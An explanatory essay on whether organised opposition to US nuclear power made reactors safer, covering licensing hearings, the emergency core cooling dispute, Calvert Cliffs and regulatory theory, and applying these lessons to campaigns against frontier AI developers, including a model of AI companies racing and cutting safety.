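# Does public opposition make a dangerous technology safer? Nuclear power and AI

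## The question, the nuclear licensing system and the competing accounts

The movement against nuclear power is a loose alliance of citizen groups, scientists, lawyers and local politicians that has tried since the early 1960s to stop, delay or restrict the building of nuclear power plants. In the United States, its members contested licences, sued regulators, lobbied legislatures and occupied building sites. Electric utilities nonetheless put about a hundred reactors into operation, but they cancelled more than half of their orders and placed no new ones between 1978 and the end of the century. People still disagree about whether the movement made nuclear power safer.

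The question has arisen again with artificial intelligence. Campaigners who fear a catastrophe from AI want to stop or slow the companies that train the most capable models. Their pressure might make AI safer, or it might just make AI more expensive or push the work towards developers who take less care. Like the anti-nuclear movement, these campaigners practise adversarial opposition, meaning organised pressure from outside government and industry to stop, delay or restrict a technology. The nuclear fight is a good source of evidence because it is sixty years old and well documented in licensing files, accident records and construction accounts.

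### What "safer" can mean

The claim that a campaign made nuclear power safer can mean three things. The first is that each operating reactor became less likely to have an accident (safety per unit). The second is that the country's total reactor risk fell, which a campaign can achieve without improving any plant if fewer are built. The third is that fewer people were harmed overall, counting harm from whatever generated the electricity instead (total harm). Total harm can rise even if every reactor gets safer and the number of reactors falls.

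Some old estimates show how much these measures can differ. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who at one point gave forty public lectures a year in defence of nuclear power, cites them in his chapter *Nuclear Power*. The Reactor Safety Study, a government study of 1975, estimated that an average meltdown would kill about 400 people and that there might be one in every 20,000 years of plant operation, or 0.02 deaths per reactor per year. Cohen compared this with about 25 deaths a year from the air pollution of one coal plant. Suppose a country plans 100 reactors, and a campaign prevents 50 of them and halves the accident risk of the rest. Expected deaths from reactors fall from 2 a year to 0.5. But if utilities build 50 coal plants instead, those plants kill about 1,250 people a year.

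Many people distrusted the reactor figure. Critics said the study had missed many of the ways a major accident could happen, and in January 1979 the government's own regulator withdrew its full endorsement of the executive summary, as Walker and Wellock (2010) recount in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*. Still, if the true risk were a hundred times higher, the imaginary campaign would save 150 lives a year from reactor accidents, while coal would still kill 1,250 people a year. The assumption that coal would replace the reactors matters much more. If demand for electricity is lower than planned and nobody builds anything in place of the 50 reactors, the campaign succeeds on every measure.

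Public opposition can make things worse through displacement, which happens when people restrict an activity and it moves to a substitute, a place or a company that may be more dangerous. Restricting nuclear power mostly led to the use of another fuel, while restricting AI would more likely shift the work to another developer or country.

### How a US reactor got its licence

The federal government had a near monopoly on nuclear technology until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the business to private companies. The Act also made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made the country's nuclear weapons, responsible for both promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes how the AEC subsidised and publicised the industry while also inspecting it and enforcing the rules. Commissioner Willard Libby said in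 1955 that the great hazard was "unnecessary regulation" killing the technology at birth. The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC was, if anything, more impatient for reactors.

In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, and in January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its job of regulating nuclear power but not its job of promoting it. Dean Hansell, a former assistant attorney general of Illinois, complained in his 1982 guide for opponents, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, that the NRC still behaved more like the industry's partner than a neutral regulator.

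A utility needed two approvals. The first was a construction permit, which did not require finished engineering. The AEC wanted "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public. The second was an operating licence, which the utility needed before it could load fuel into the completed plant. Walker and Wellock report that AEC officials knew it was debatable to let construction begin with safety questions still open, but saw no alternative because reactor designs were new and the government wanted plants quickly. As a result, regulators could write a new rule when a plant was half built and make the owner change what was already there. A required change to a plant that is finished or under construction is called a backfit.

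By the late 1970s, an application for a construction permit triggered four separate reviews, which the economist Linda Cohen describes in *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979).

The NRC's staff examined the plant's safety and, separately, its effects on the environment. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, did its own safety review. The staff and the Justice Department checked for antitrust problems. After the staff reviews, a three-member licensing board, usually a lawyer, a nuclear engineer and an environmental scientist, held public hearings.

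Opponents could take part in the licensing process at the hearing. A citizen group, or a state or local government, could petition to become an intervenor, a full party to the case. It had to show standing, meaning some interest of its own that the outcome could affect, and file contentions, the specific issues it wanted to dispute. Once the board admitted it, the intervenor could call expert witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. If it lost, it could take the case to an appeal board, then to the commissioners, and then to a federal court.

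Intervening in a licensing case was very unlikely to stop a plant. When Hansell wrote his guide, the NRC had never refused a utility a licence for a nuclear plant. Intervenors could not normally challenge the regulations in an individual case, because the agency dealt with those in separate rulemaking hearings. Judges deferred to the agency on technical matters and overruled it mainly on its reading of the law. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, for example, a federal appeals court told the AEC to carry out proper environmental reviews.

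But a case took time and added to a utility's costs. According to Linda Cohen's figures, utilities that applied for a construction permit in 1966 waited an average of 13 months, and those that applied in 1970 waited almost 38. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each month of delay cost about a third of one percent of the construction bill. Hansell thought cases also had a less visible effect, because staff normally did a more thorough review when they expected an intervenor's lawyer to question them about it.

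### The movement from the 1960s to Fukushima

Public fear of radiation began with weapons. Fallout from bomb tests became front-page news, and the first widespread objections to power plants followed. New Yorkers fought a reactor their utility planned at Ravenswood, in Queens, and Californians fought one at Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault. Both projects were abandoned by 1964. The opponents objected to these particular sites, and nuclear power itself remained popular.

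Utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967, many of them far larger than any in operation, just as a national environmental movement was forming. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) cites a contemporary estimate that opponents intervened in most licensing cases from about 1968. In the early 1970s, reactor licensing stopped for 18 months after the Calvert Cliffs court ruling. In 1972 a coalition of sixty citizen groups joined a long national hearing on emergency core cooling, the systems that flood a reactor with water if it loses its normal coolant. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall 1974) called it the first hearing at which the public could investigate how the AEC made safety policy.

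Mass civil disobedience came a few years later. The historian Daniel Pope, in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, highlights the demonstrations at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977 and at Diablo Canyon, California, in 1981, where thousands were arrested. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation, and about half of the reactor core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. One survey afterwards found, for the first time, more Americans against building new reactors than in favour, though polls also suggested that the public did not want to close the existing ones. During the 1980s many activists turned to nuclear weapons, while state governments continued the fight over power plants, in some cases by refusing to help plan evacuations.

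On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, and contaminated large areas around it. Italian voters effectively shut down their country's nuclear industry the next year. After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, Japan sharply cut its nuclear programme and protests resumed in Berlin.

### Four accounts of what the opposition did

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), founded in 1969, holds the watchdog account, that reactors can never be perfectly safe but outsiders can make them safer by finding faults that the industry and its regulator would otherwise leave uncorrected. The slogan on the group's *Nuclear Power* page is "Safe? No. Safer? Yes.", and its staff describe themselves as neither for nor against nuclear power. They expose problems at individual plants, petition the NRC, testify before Congress and give technical help to people who live nearby.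 UCS counts alerting the public to defects in reactor cooling systems among its major accomplishments. But David Lochbaum, who worked in the industry for more than 17 years before becoming the group's nuclear safety engineer, told the Senate that far too many of the issues he worked on had also occupied his predecessors.

Bernard Cohen gave the best-known statement of the ratchet account in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He argued that as public concern grew in the early 1970s, regulators responded in the only way they could, by adding requirements. They rarely removed one, even when experience showed it was stricter than necessary. Cohen thought this ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of a plant. He attributed it to political pressure because, apart from the lessons of Three Mile Island, he saw no new technical finding that called for the extra spending. He was less sure about the effect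 on safety. Each new device presumably fixed the problem it was meant for, but more pipes and wires also meant more things to break, and he found it hard to say which effect was larger.

The displacement account comes from economists who study which power stations ran in place of reactors that closed or never got built, and how many people the extra pollution killed. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate that after Three Mile Island, the United States could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths and some 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide by replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power. They blame the accident and the turn in public opinion that followed, which is not the same as blaming protesters. Any such estimate depends on how many reactors utilities would have built if the public had stayed calm.

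Protest may have stopped few reactors, according to people who think that economics and management mattered more. They include the sociologists John Campbell and James Jasper and the energy researchers Hultman and Koomey (2013), whose *Three Mile Island* points out that 40 percent of US reactor cancellations came before the accident. Their longer piece, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, lists what else was going wrong. Electricity demand had grown by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, when the oil shocks cut growth to around 3 percent. Utilities like to keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at the peak, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates reached about 20 percent. Companies had started building some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete. A congressional committee that looked into construction delays in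 1981, quoted by Hansell, also blamed the difficulty of the technology, trouble raising capital and mistakes by utility managers. Some activists would agree that they were bystanders. Terry Lodge, an anti-nuclear lawyer in Ohio whom Benson quotes, said, "We were gnats flying around the giant's head."

More than one of these accounts can be true. Campaigners could have made each reactor a little safer, as UCS believes, and also helped to keep coal plants open. If Hultman and Koomey are right, though, campaigners deserve less of both the credit and the blame, because most of the reactors that were never built would not have been built even without the campaigns.

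### The problem of attribution

Walker and Wellock compare two plants in New England. The owners of Yankee Rowe, in Massachusetts, applied for a construction permit in 1956 and received their operating licence in 1960, with no protests. The owners of Seabrook applied in 1973 and didn't receive their operating licence until 1990, after lawsuits and angry demonstrations. The demonstrations are not the only possible explanation for the longer wait, because Seabrook was also more than six times as large, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened while its owners were trying to finish and license it.

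The cause of licensing delays is just as hard to establish. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's caseload grew by about 600 percent and its regulatory staff by about 50 percent, so permits would have slowed down even without opponents. Linda Cohen found that cases in which intervenors raised accident safety took about 11 months longer than other cases from the same year. But licensing boards rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections she counted, and she concluded that the delays came mainly from the regulators' own doubts about safety. Intervenors may have caused those doubts, picked plants that already worried the staff, or simply raised the same worries.

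Benson asked whether longer licensing made reactors safer. He found that a reactor whose operating licence took 1 percent longer had about 0.4 percent fewer reported low-level safety incidents once it was running. He allowed for the reactor's age, its technical features and political conditions, but says his data cannot show that the scrutiny caused the difference.

Sometimes the contributions cannot be separated even in principle. The AEC's own expert advisers first raised the alarm about core meltdown in the 1960s, and a government test in Idaho then suggested that emergency cooling might fail. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, but UCS publicised them, and the AEC held its hearing and revised its rules. The campaigners relied on the engineers for a test to publicise, and without the campaigners the agency might well have settled the matter in private, on easier terms. If the revision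 needed both groups, the credit cannot sensibly be divided into percentages.

The causes also reinforced one another. Pope describes a spiral in which opposition led to more regulation, which raised costs and delayed projects, and the late, expensive projects attracted more opposition. Koomey and Hultman doubt that anyone will ever know exactly how much to blame on Three Mile Island and how much on everything else, but even a rough answer matters for planning new reactors. When utilities were planning them in the 2000s, the Regulatory Assistance Project (2008), which wrote for utility regulators, noted that the industry usually blamed the licensing process, erratic regulation, overindulged intervenors and public fear. Regulators were hearing that all of these now had remedies. The Project warned that if the real causes lay elsewhere, nobody could forecast the cost of the next reactor with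 any confidence.

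## What theory predicts about outside pressure on risky industries

Nuclear power's record is complicated, so it helps to know what to look for before examining it. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have modelled how outsiders affect a regulator or a company, and philosophers have modelled how rivalry affects caution. These models make quite different predictions about safety.

### A third party at the table

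*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) models as a game the dilemma of a regulator who deals with the same few companies for years. Long acquaintance helps the two sides cooperate, which saves money and often reduces harm. But it also helps a company capture the regulator, who then starts to put the company's interests ahead of the public's.

The game comes from the political scientist John Scholz. A company emits sulphur. It can honour the purpose of the pollution rules or evade it, while the agency can enforce the rules flexibly or to the letter. In Scholz's example, the results each year are:

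| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons removed, costing the company $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the agency and the company meet only once, each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. By being strict, the agency gets 125 tons instead of 100 from an honest company and 75 instead of 50 from a cheat. The company saves a million dollars by evading, whether the agency is strict or flexible. They therefore end up with 75 tons at $3 million, when they could have had 100 tons at $2 million. If they expect to keep meeting, the agency can play tit for tat, starting out flexible, turning strict when the company cheats, and relenting when it complies. A company that cares enough about the future will then cooperate.

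Capture can ruin this arrangement. Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as the weight that the agency gives to the company's payoff alongside the public's. A little capture can be useful, because an agency that counts the company's costs won't insist on an expensive scrubber after the company has found a cheaper way to clean up. But if the agency gives the company's payoff too much weight, it won't mind cheating enough to retaliate.

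Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, which gives a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a place in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and the same right to sue or prosecute. A company that wants to cheat without being punished must then win over the regulator and every group that could take it to court. If there are four such groups, all as easy to lobby as the regulator, it must spend five times as much on lobbying. Some activists would be impossible to buy, and Ayres and Braithwaite give the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader as an example. Members can also throw out a leader who sells out, or start a rival group.

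But a zealous group may punish a company that is cooperating, and one such group is enough to end the cooperation. The company then has no reason to do more than the rules strictly require, and the result is again 75 tons for $3 million.

Ayres and Braithwaite think that exclusion makes groups zealous. A group that can't tell whether a company is cheating will always want strict enforcement, since that removes more sulphur whether or not the company cheats. A group that has no part in the negotiations seeks symbolic victories because it can offer its members nothing else. Ayres and Braithwaite expect groups to become more practical once they have real power, and believe the Swedish and Australian trade union federations did so.

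There wasn't much evidence for tripartism when Ayres and Braithwaite wrote their book. Scholz had compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved, which seems to count against tripartism. However, he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may itself produce complaints. In an earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as "purely theoretical" and called on others to find out where it held. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, argues that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups influence regulation. Reiss (2012) argues that close ties between industry and regulators sometimes serve the public, and that only empirical work can show when.

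An intervenor in an American nuclear case had only some of these rights, and got them late in the process. Ayres and Braithwaite call this back-end participation and blame it for much of what had gone wrong in American administrative law, where groups fought in court for rules that would limit an agency's discretion. If nuclear intervenors turn out to have caused a lot of delay and little improvement in safety, that would count against the American hearing system, but it wouldn't refute tripartism.

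### Rules that do not fit the risk

In *Going by the Book*, Bardach and Kagan (1982) describe a safety director at a large aluminium company, whom they call Al Schaefer. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, wanted rear exits in ten small lunchrooms at a smelter. He applied a rule requiring a second exit from public gathering places such as restaurants. OSHA worried that molten metal might spill into the corridor, start a fire and trap the workers. But the lunchrooms had cinder-block walls, only the wooden door could burn, and the plant had run for 15 years without such an accident. The exits would cost $6,000 each, and Schaefer said he could use that money to reduce real risks in plenty of other places.

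Bardach and Kagan think most of the anger at regulation comes from rules that make sense for a whole country but not at a particular site. They also wrote the reply an OSHA official might give, drawing on interviews with many regulators. The official would say that OSHA covered almost five million workplaces, and that a manual with an exact rule for every hazard in each one would be too large to carry by hand. The official would add that inspectors who could waive rules on the spot would be open to bribery and intimidation, and that any unavoidable mistakes should be on the side of safety.

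Self-interest can also explain the official's position. *The Regulatory Ratchet* (Lee 2019) argues that regulators respond to the benefits and costs they personally expect from a rule, regardless of how well it addresses the problem. For society, a safety device is worth buying if its price is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance that it will prevent it. But an official who would be blamed for an accident and pays nothing for the device benefits from any reduction in the chance of an accident, however small. If the ten lunchroom exits had a one in 10,000 chance of ever saving a life, the company would be spending the equivalent of $600 million per life saved, and it would still be in the official's interest to insist on them.

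Campaigners can worsen this by making blame more damaging to officials. It is easier to sue an official for using judgement than for following the rules. Kagan (1993), in *Do Lawyers Cause Adversarial Legalism?*, uses the term adversarial legalism for the American habit of settling policy through contests between lawyers. The parties invoke formal rights, threaten to go to court and gather the evidence themselves instead of leaving it to an official, and nobody can be sure who will win. Kagan traces the habit mainly to Americans' distrust of government and to a constitution that splits authority among many bodies, so that people use lawsuits to control officials whom a European ministry would control with direct orders.

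Kagan also sees benefits in litigation, which he thinks lets ordinary people challenge an arrogant or incompetent agency and makes officials look harder at the evidence. In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, a 2026 interview in The Regulatory Review, he said the threat of litigation makes officials "more legalistic and unbending" but can also make them pay full attention to a law's purpose. The more thorough staff reviews that Hansell noticed in contested nuclear cases are an example of these benefits. Kagan said litigation should play as small a role in regulation as possible, but he considered it essential when a company persistently breaks the rules or an agency ignores the evidence.

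If blame works like this, safety spending should rise faster than safety, and it should rise even where there is little risk. For example, according to a 1979 article in the Cato Institute's archive, OSHA inspectors made more than half of their visits to small firms, which had less than a fifth of the serious injuries. Safety could even fall if the required devices use up money and attention that a plant's managers would have devoted to a greater danger.

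The theory also predicts ratcheting. *Does Regulation Always Tighten?*, a post on the blog The Incidental Economist, quotes the argument that if people demand stricter rules after a disaster but never ask for looser ones after a long quiet spell, the rules can only get stricter. The post accepts the logic but says the world doesn't work that way, because special interests often get rules weakened. Rules do move in both directions, and which direction wins in a given industry presumably depends on how hard its opponents push compared with its lobbyists. Nuclear power had strong opponents and a famous accident in 1979, so if ratcheting happens in any industry, it should have happened there.

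### Which companies give in

Campaigners can also skip the regulator and put pressure directly on a company, a practice that political scientists call private politics. Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, model a campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The activist demands a change, promises a reward if the company makes it, and threatens some harm if it doesn't. The company concedes if

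π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h,

where π is its profit, x_0 is what it does now, x_D is what the activist demands, r is the reward and h is the harm. In other words, it gives in when the reward and the threat together are worth at least as much as the change would cost. If the change would cost $10 million and the activist's praise is worth $2 million, the activist has to threaten a boycott that would cost the company at least $8 million.

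The activist doesn't know whether the company will do this calculation. With probability p the company is responsive and will do it. Otherwise it is recalcitrant and will refuse any demand. The activist has to deliver the reward only if the company concedes, and has to carry out the boycott only if it refuses. Threatening a company that is likely to concede therefore has a low expected cost. Baron and Diermeier work through a version in which costs rise with the square of the effort. If rewards and harms cost the same to deliver, the best threat is p/(1 − p) times as large as the best reward. The two are equal at p = 0.5. At p = 0.8 the threat is four times the reward, and the activist can demand two and a half times as much improvement as at p = 0.5.

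Activists will therefore choose targets that are likely to give in, on issues the public cares about, where the campaign is cheap to run. The target need not be the most dangerous company in its industry. A good record doesn't protect a company, because activists ask for more than it already does. If a company is careful because it worries about its reputation, that worry makes it a better target than a reckless competitor that doesn't care what people think.

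Baron and Diermeier describe two ways companies might respond when they expect to be targeted. One is to improve before anyone asks. When there are several possible targets, each wants to look a little better than the others so that the activist goes elsewhere, and the whole industry may improve even though the activist attacks only one company. The other is to act tough so that activists don't see them as easy targets. A single company has little reason to improve early unless it can trust the activist not to return immediately with a new demand, and a company already under attack will fight if it expects a concession to lead to a bigger demand. This is a serious problem for a movement that wants to abolish a technology, because it can hardly promise to be satisfied with a better containment building or a longer safety test, and its targets therefore have less reason to offer one.

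A movement with more than one organisation may be able to get around this. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, a later paper on private politics, describes how the confrontational Rainforest Action Network put pressure on the office supplier Staples, which made Greenpeace a more appealing partner for the company. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, in which a movement's extreme wing affects support for its moderates. The effect can also be negative, if the extremists discredit the rest of the movement.

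Private politics fits AI better than nuclear power. An American household in 1975 could not switch to another electric utility, so opponents of reactors had little direct leverage over the utilities. AI companies have users, employees and investors who can leave.

### Rivals who cut corners

A company under pressure may also be in a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

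A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. By giving up a little safety, a team becomes slightly more likely to win and slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster at that point is

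1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. Take μ = 1 and e = 1. Two teams then face a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five teams face 80 percent. If the enmity falls by half, the figures drop to zero and 60 percent. Doubling μ, so that skill matters more compared with corner-cutting, has the same effect.

Disaster becomes more likely when teams know how capable they are. With two teams and the same starting values, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67 percent if both teams know each other's. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

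This seems to conflict with tripartism, in which outsiders are supposed to see everything the regulator sees. The two can be reconciled if outsiders demand information about a company's precautions but let it keep its technical progress confidential, though it may be hard to publish the precautions without revealing the progress.

The model has no campaigners, but they are easy to add. When all the capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e. If e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6, its safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If protesters slow only the leader and cut its lead to 0.3, the chance rises to 70 percent. Slowing every team by the same amount leaves the lead, and therefore the danger, unchanged. A rule that forced every team to keep its safety at 0.8 or higher would cap the chance of disaster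 at 20 percent. The same rule applied to only some teams could let a team it doesn't cover win the race.

The model assumes a prize that only one team can win. If several companies can do well from AI, or if customers and courts punish carelessness, a company gains less by taking risks to finish first. Utilities building reactors were not in such a race, since each had its own territory and customers. The model is therefore of little use for understanding Seabrook, but it gives reason to worry about AI campaigns that hit one developer much harder than the others.

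### When a campaign reduces total harm

Whatever the mechanism, a campaign's effect on total harm depends on four quantities. The target's output and its hazard per unit of output before the campaign are both set to 1. The campaign cuts the hazard per unit by a fraction s and the output by a fraction d. A substitute replaces a share m of the lost output, and each unit of it is k times as hazardous as a unit of the target's output originally was.

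After the campaign, the harm from the target is (1 − d)(1 − s). The harm from the substitute is d × m × k. The total used to be 1, so it has fallen if

1 − (1 − d)(1 − s) > d × m × k.

Suppose a campaign makes the target 30 percent safer and 20 percent smaller, and a substitute fills 80 percent of the gap. If the target's original harm is 1, that harm falls by 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.44. If the substitute is k times as dangerous as the target was at the start, it adds 0.2 × 0.8 × k, or 0.16k. The campaign reduces total harm only if k is below 2.75.

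Changing one input at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Change to the example | Campaign helps if k is below |
|---|---|
| No change (s = 0.3, d = 0.2, m = 0.8) | 2.75 |
| No safety gain (s = 0) | 1.25 |
| Twice the safety gain (s = 0.6) | 4.25 |
| Smaller cut in output (d = 0.05) | 8.4 |
| Larger cut in output (d = 0.5) | 1.6 |
| Half as much replacement (m = 0.4) | 5.5 |
| Full replacement (m = 1) | 2.2 |

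A campaign that makes the target safer and hardly shrinks it can do net good even if the substitute is fairly dangerous. If the campaign mostly shrinks the target, the limit on how dangerous the substitute can be is much lower. If it closes the target altogether, s no longer matters, and the campaign does net good only if k is below 1/m. A substitute that is no more dangerous than the original can't make a campaign do net harm unless the campaign has also made the target more dangerous. On the old estimates that Cohen cited for nuclear power and coal, however, k was about 1,250. At that value, the campaign in the example would do net harm if coal replaced more than about 0.2 percent of the lost electricity.

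The models help explain what changes s, d and k. A well-informed watchdog raises s. Rules that don't fit the risk raise costs, and therefore d, but add little to s. If activists target the companies that care most about their reputations, the work may move to companies that care less, which raises k.

The formula holds the hazard of the rest of the industry constant, but a campaign could start the race to the top that Baron and Diermeier describe, or the race to the bottom that Armstrong and colleagues do. Suppose the target has one rival of the same size and the same original hazard, and k is 1. The campaign in the example then reduces harm by 0.28, but a 28 percent rise in the rival's hazard would cancel the whole reduction. The formula also counts only harm, so it leaves out any good that people would have gotten from the 4 percent of original output that disappears in the example and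 isn't replaced.

It also adds harms together. This works for air pollution and ordinary accidents, where two plants do about twice the damage of one, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once. If one AI developer has a 20 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe and another, independently, has a 50 percent chance, the chance that at least one of them causes it is 60 percent. A campaign that halves the first developer's risk, from 20 percent to 10, lowers the combined risk only from 60 percent to 55. Output is also a poor measure of this danger. If a single badly built system could do the damage, a company doesn't halve the risk by selling half as much access to it.

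The theory so far also leaves out the effect of delay. Suppose safety research reduces a technology's hazard by 10 percent each year, whether or not anyone is deploying it. If a campaign delays deployment for two years, the hazard will have fallen by 19 percent by the end of the delay, even if no company changes its practices. This benefit exists only if safety research continues during the delay. It shrinks if researchers need the newest systems for their experiments, or if less careful developers use the two years to catch up.

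## What opponents changed at particular US nuclear plants

According to the theory, outsiders improve safety when they know something the regulator doesn't, or when they make it act on something it would rather leave alone. The records of individual plants can show whether either happened. The useful questions for each plant are who found the problem, what the owner or the regulator then changed, and what would probably have happened if nobody had objected. The last answer is always partly a guess, though for some plants the guess is fairly safe.

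### The emergency core cooling hearings

In November and December 1970, engineers at a government test site in Idaho tested emergency cooling four times on a small model reactor. They heated a nine-inch core with electricity, let the water escape through a break and pumped in the emergency supply. High-pressure steam kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break. Walker points out that the model was a poor copy of a real reactor. It had one cooling loop where a power plant has two to four, so the water had fewer routes to the core. But the result surprised the engineers and cast doubt on the methods everyone used to predict how real emergency cooling systems would behave.

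Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had meanwhile found problems with the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Industry tests suggested hot cladding would swell by no more than 60 percent. At Oak Ridge it swelled by more than 100 percent in some tests, enough to block the flow of water. Manufacturers also believed cladding would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but the Oak Ridge samples turned brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950.

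So government engineers found both problems. The AEC set up a task force in early 1971, told it in March to study the problems, and tried to keep the matter quiet in the meantime. It didn't even tell the congressional committee that oversaw it until two members heard about the tests on a visit to Idaho. The committee released a letter from the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, and on 26 May the *Washington Post* reported the tests on its front page. UCS published its first report on the subject in July. Walker says it contained no new information but explained the problem in terms reporters could follow, and the television networks covered it.

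Opponents had affected the AEC's behaviour before that, though not always for the better. Intervenors were already raising doubts about emergency cooling in licensing cases, and the AEC feared that the test results would help them and delay dozens of plants. This fear was one reason for the secrecy and, after the story came out, a reason to hurry. The AEC announced interim criteria on 19 June 1971, before its task force had finished, largely to give licensing boards something to rely on. An owner now had to show by calculation that in an accident the cladding would stay below 2,300 degrees and no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam. The calculation had to assume that all the emergency water injected in the first phase of the accident would be lost, as it had been in Idaho.

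Under these rules, owners of reactors licensed before 1968 had to improve their emergency cooling by July 1974. Some newer plants had to run at lower power, by an estimated 7 or 8 percent at Turkey Point in Florida and 2 percent at Indian Point 2 in New York. The publicity also helped the research budget a little. The AEC had let spending on the safety of ordinary reactors fall from more than $30 million a year to about $23 million, and eight of the twelve researchers supporting the main cooling project in Idaho were about to lose their jobs. Seaborg now asked the White House budget office for money "on a crash basis" and got $2 million, though one of his senior officials thought the AEC needed $30 or $40 million.

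UCS was also fighting the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, where it filed 31 objections about radiation and safety. According to Judge McGowan (1974) in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the licensing board rejected 17, UCS dropped three, and one got a hearing. The other ten challenged the AEC's regulations or its cooling criteria. Ten days before the Pilgrim hearing, the AEC announced a national hearing on the criteria, and the board ruled that objections to them belonged there. Pilgrim got its licence in September 1972. The board for Indian Point 2 had already caused the AEC more trouble than UCS did at Pilgrim when it said in December 1971 that it didn't have enough information to license the plant, given the doubts about emergency cooling and the interim criteria.

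The national hearing opened in January 1972. The participants were the AEC's staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities, and the coalition of sixty citizen groups, with UCS as its technical arm. Ford and Kendall, in their UCS assessment of the hearing, put the oral testimony alone at 20,000 pages. The coalition could question the AEC's experts, some of whom had doubts of their own. William Cottrell, who ran the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, had privately told the AEC that the 2,300-degree limit might not always prevent the cladding from becoming brittle. Members of the AEC's task force disagreed about whether its computer programs were reliable. UCS had made both criticisms publicly in October 1971, and the AEC could have dismissed them as coming from activists, but that was much harder after government engineers had argued about the same points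 at a public hearing.

The AEC issued its permanent criteria in December 1973. It kept three of the four interim criteria with changes of wording and lowered the fourth, the temperature limit, from 2,300 degrees to 2,200. It also added a limit on how much of the cladding's thickness could oxidise.

This wasn't enough for Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth, who wanted the AEC to shut down 20 operating plants or make them run at lower power. They argued that the AEC's regulations required "abundant" emergency cooling, and that a plant could meet the interim criteria without having it. Judge Robinson (1975), in *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, ruled against them. He wrote that the interim criteria defined what the AEC meant by "abundant", and that the law required reasonable assurance of safety, not a guarantee. Most of the witnesses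 at the national hearing thought plants could safely run under the interim criteria. Some had called for stricter ones, but Robinson reasoned that an agency that had to close plants whenever a witness wanted stricter rules would be reluctant to investigate whether it needed them.

Without the opponents, the AEC would probably still have tightened its requirements, since it had a task force at work before the public knew anything and its own advisory committee had been asking for more research for years. But the AEC might well have done so in private and kept the 2,300-degree limit. The opponents can take some credit for the lower limit and most of the credit for the public record, but none for the discovery. Walker thinks some important points got too little attention in the public argument, such as the tests that had gone well and the low odds of a pipe break.

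### Calvert Cliffs

Citizens sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court held that an AEC rule violated the National Environmental Policy Act. The act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environment "to the fullest extent possible", but the rule forbade licensing boards to weigh the environmental evidence unless somebody challenged the staff's conclusions.

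The AEC then had to prepare an environmental impact statement for each new construction permit and re-examine the plants it had licensed since the start of 1970. As the reviews expanded, applicants had to compare a plant's costs with its benefits and show that people needed the electricity. From 1974, they also had to consider whether energy conservation could meet that need instead.

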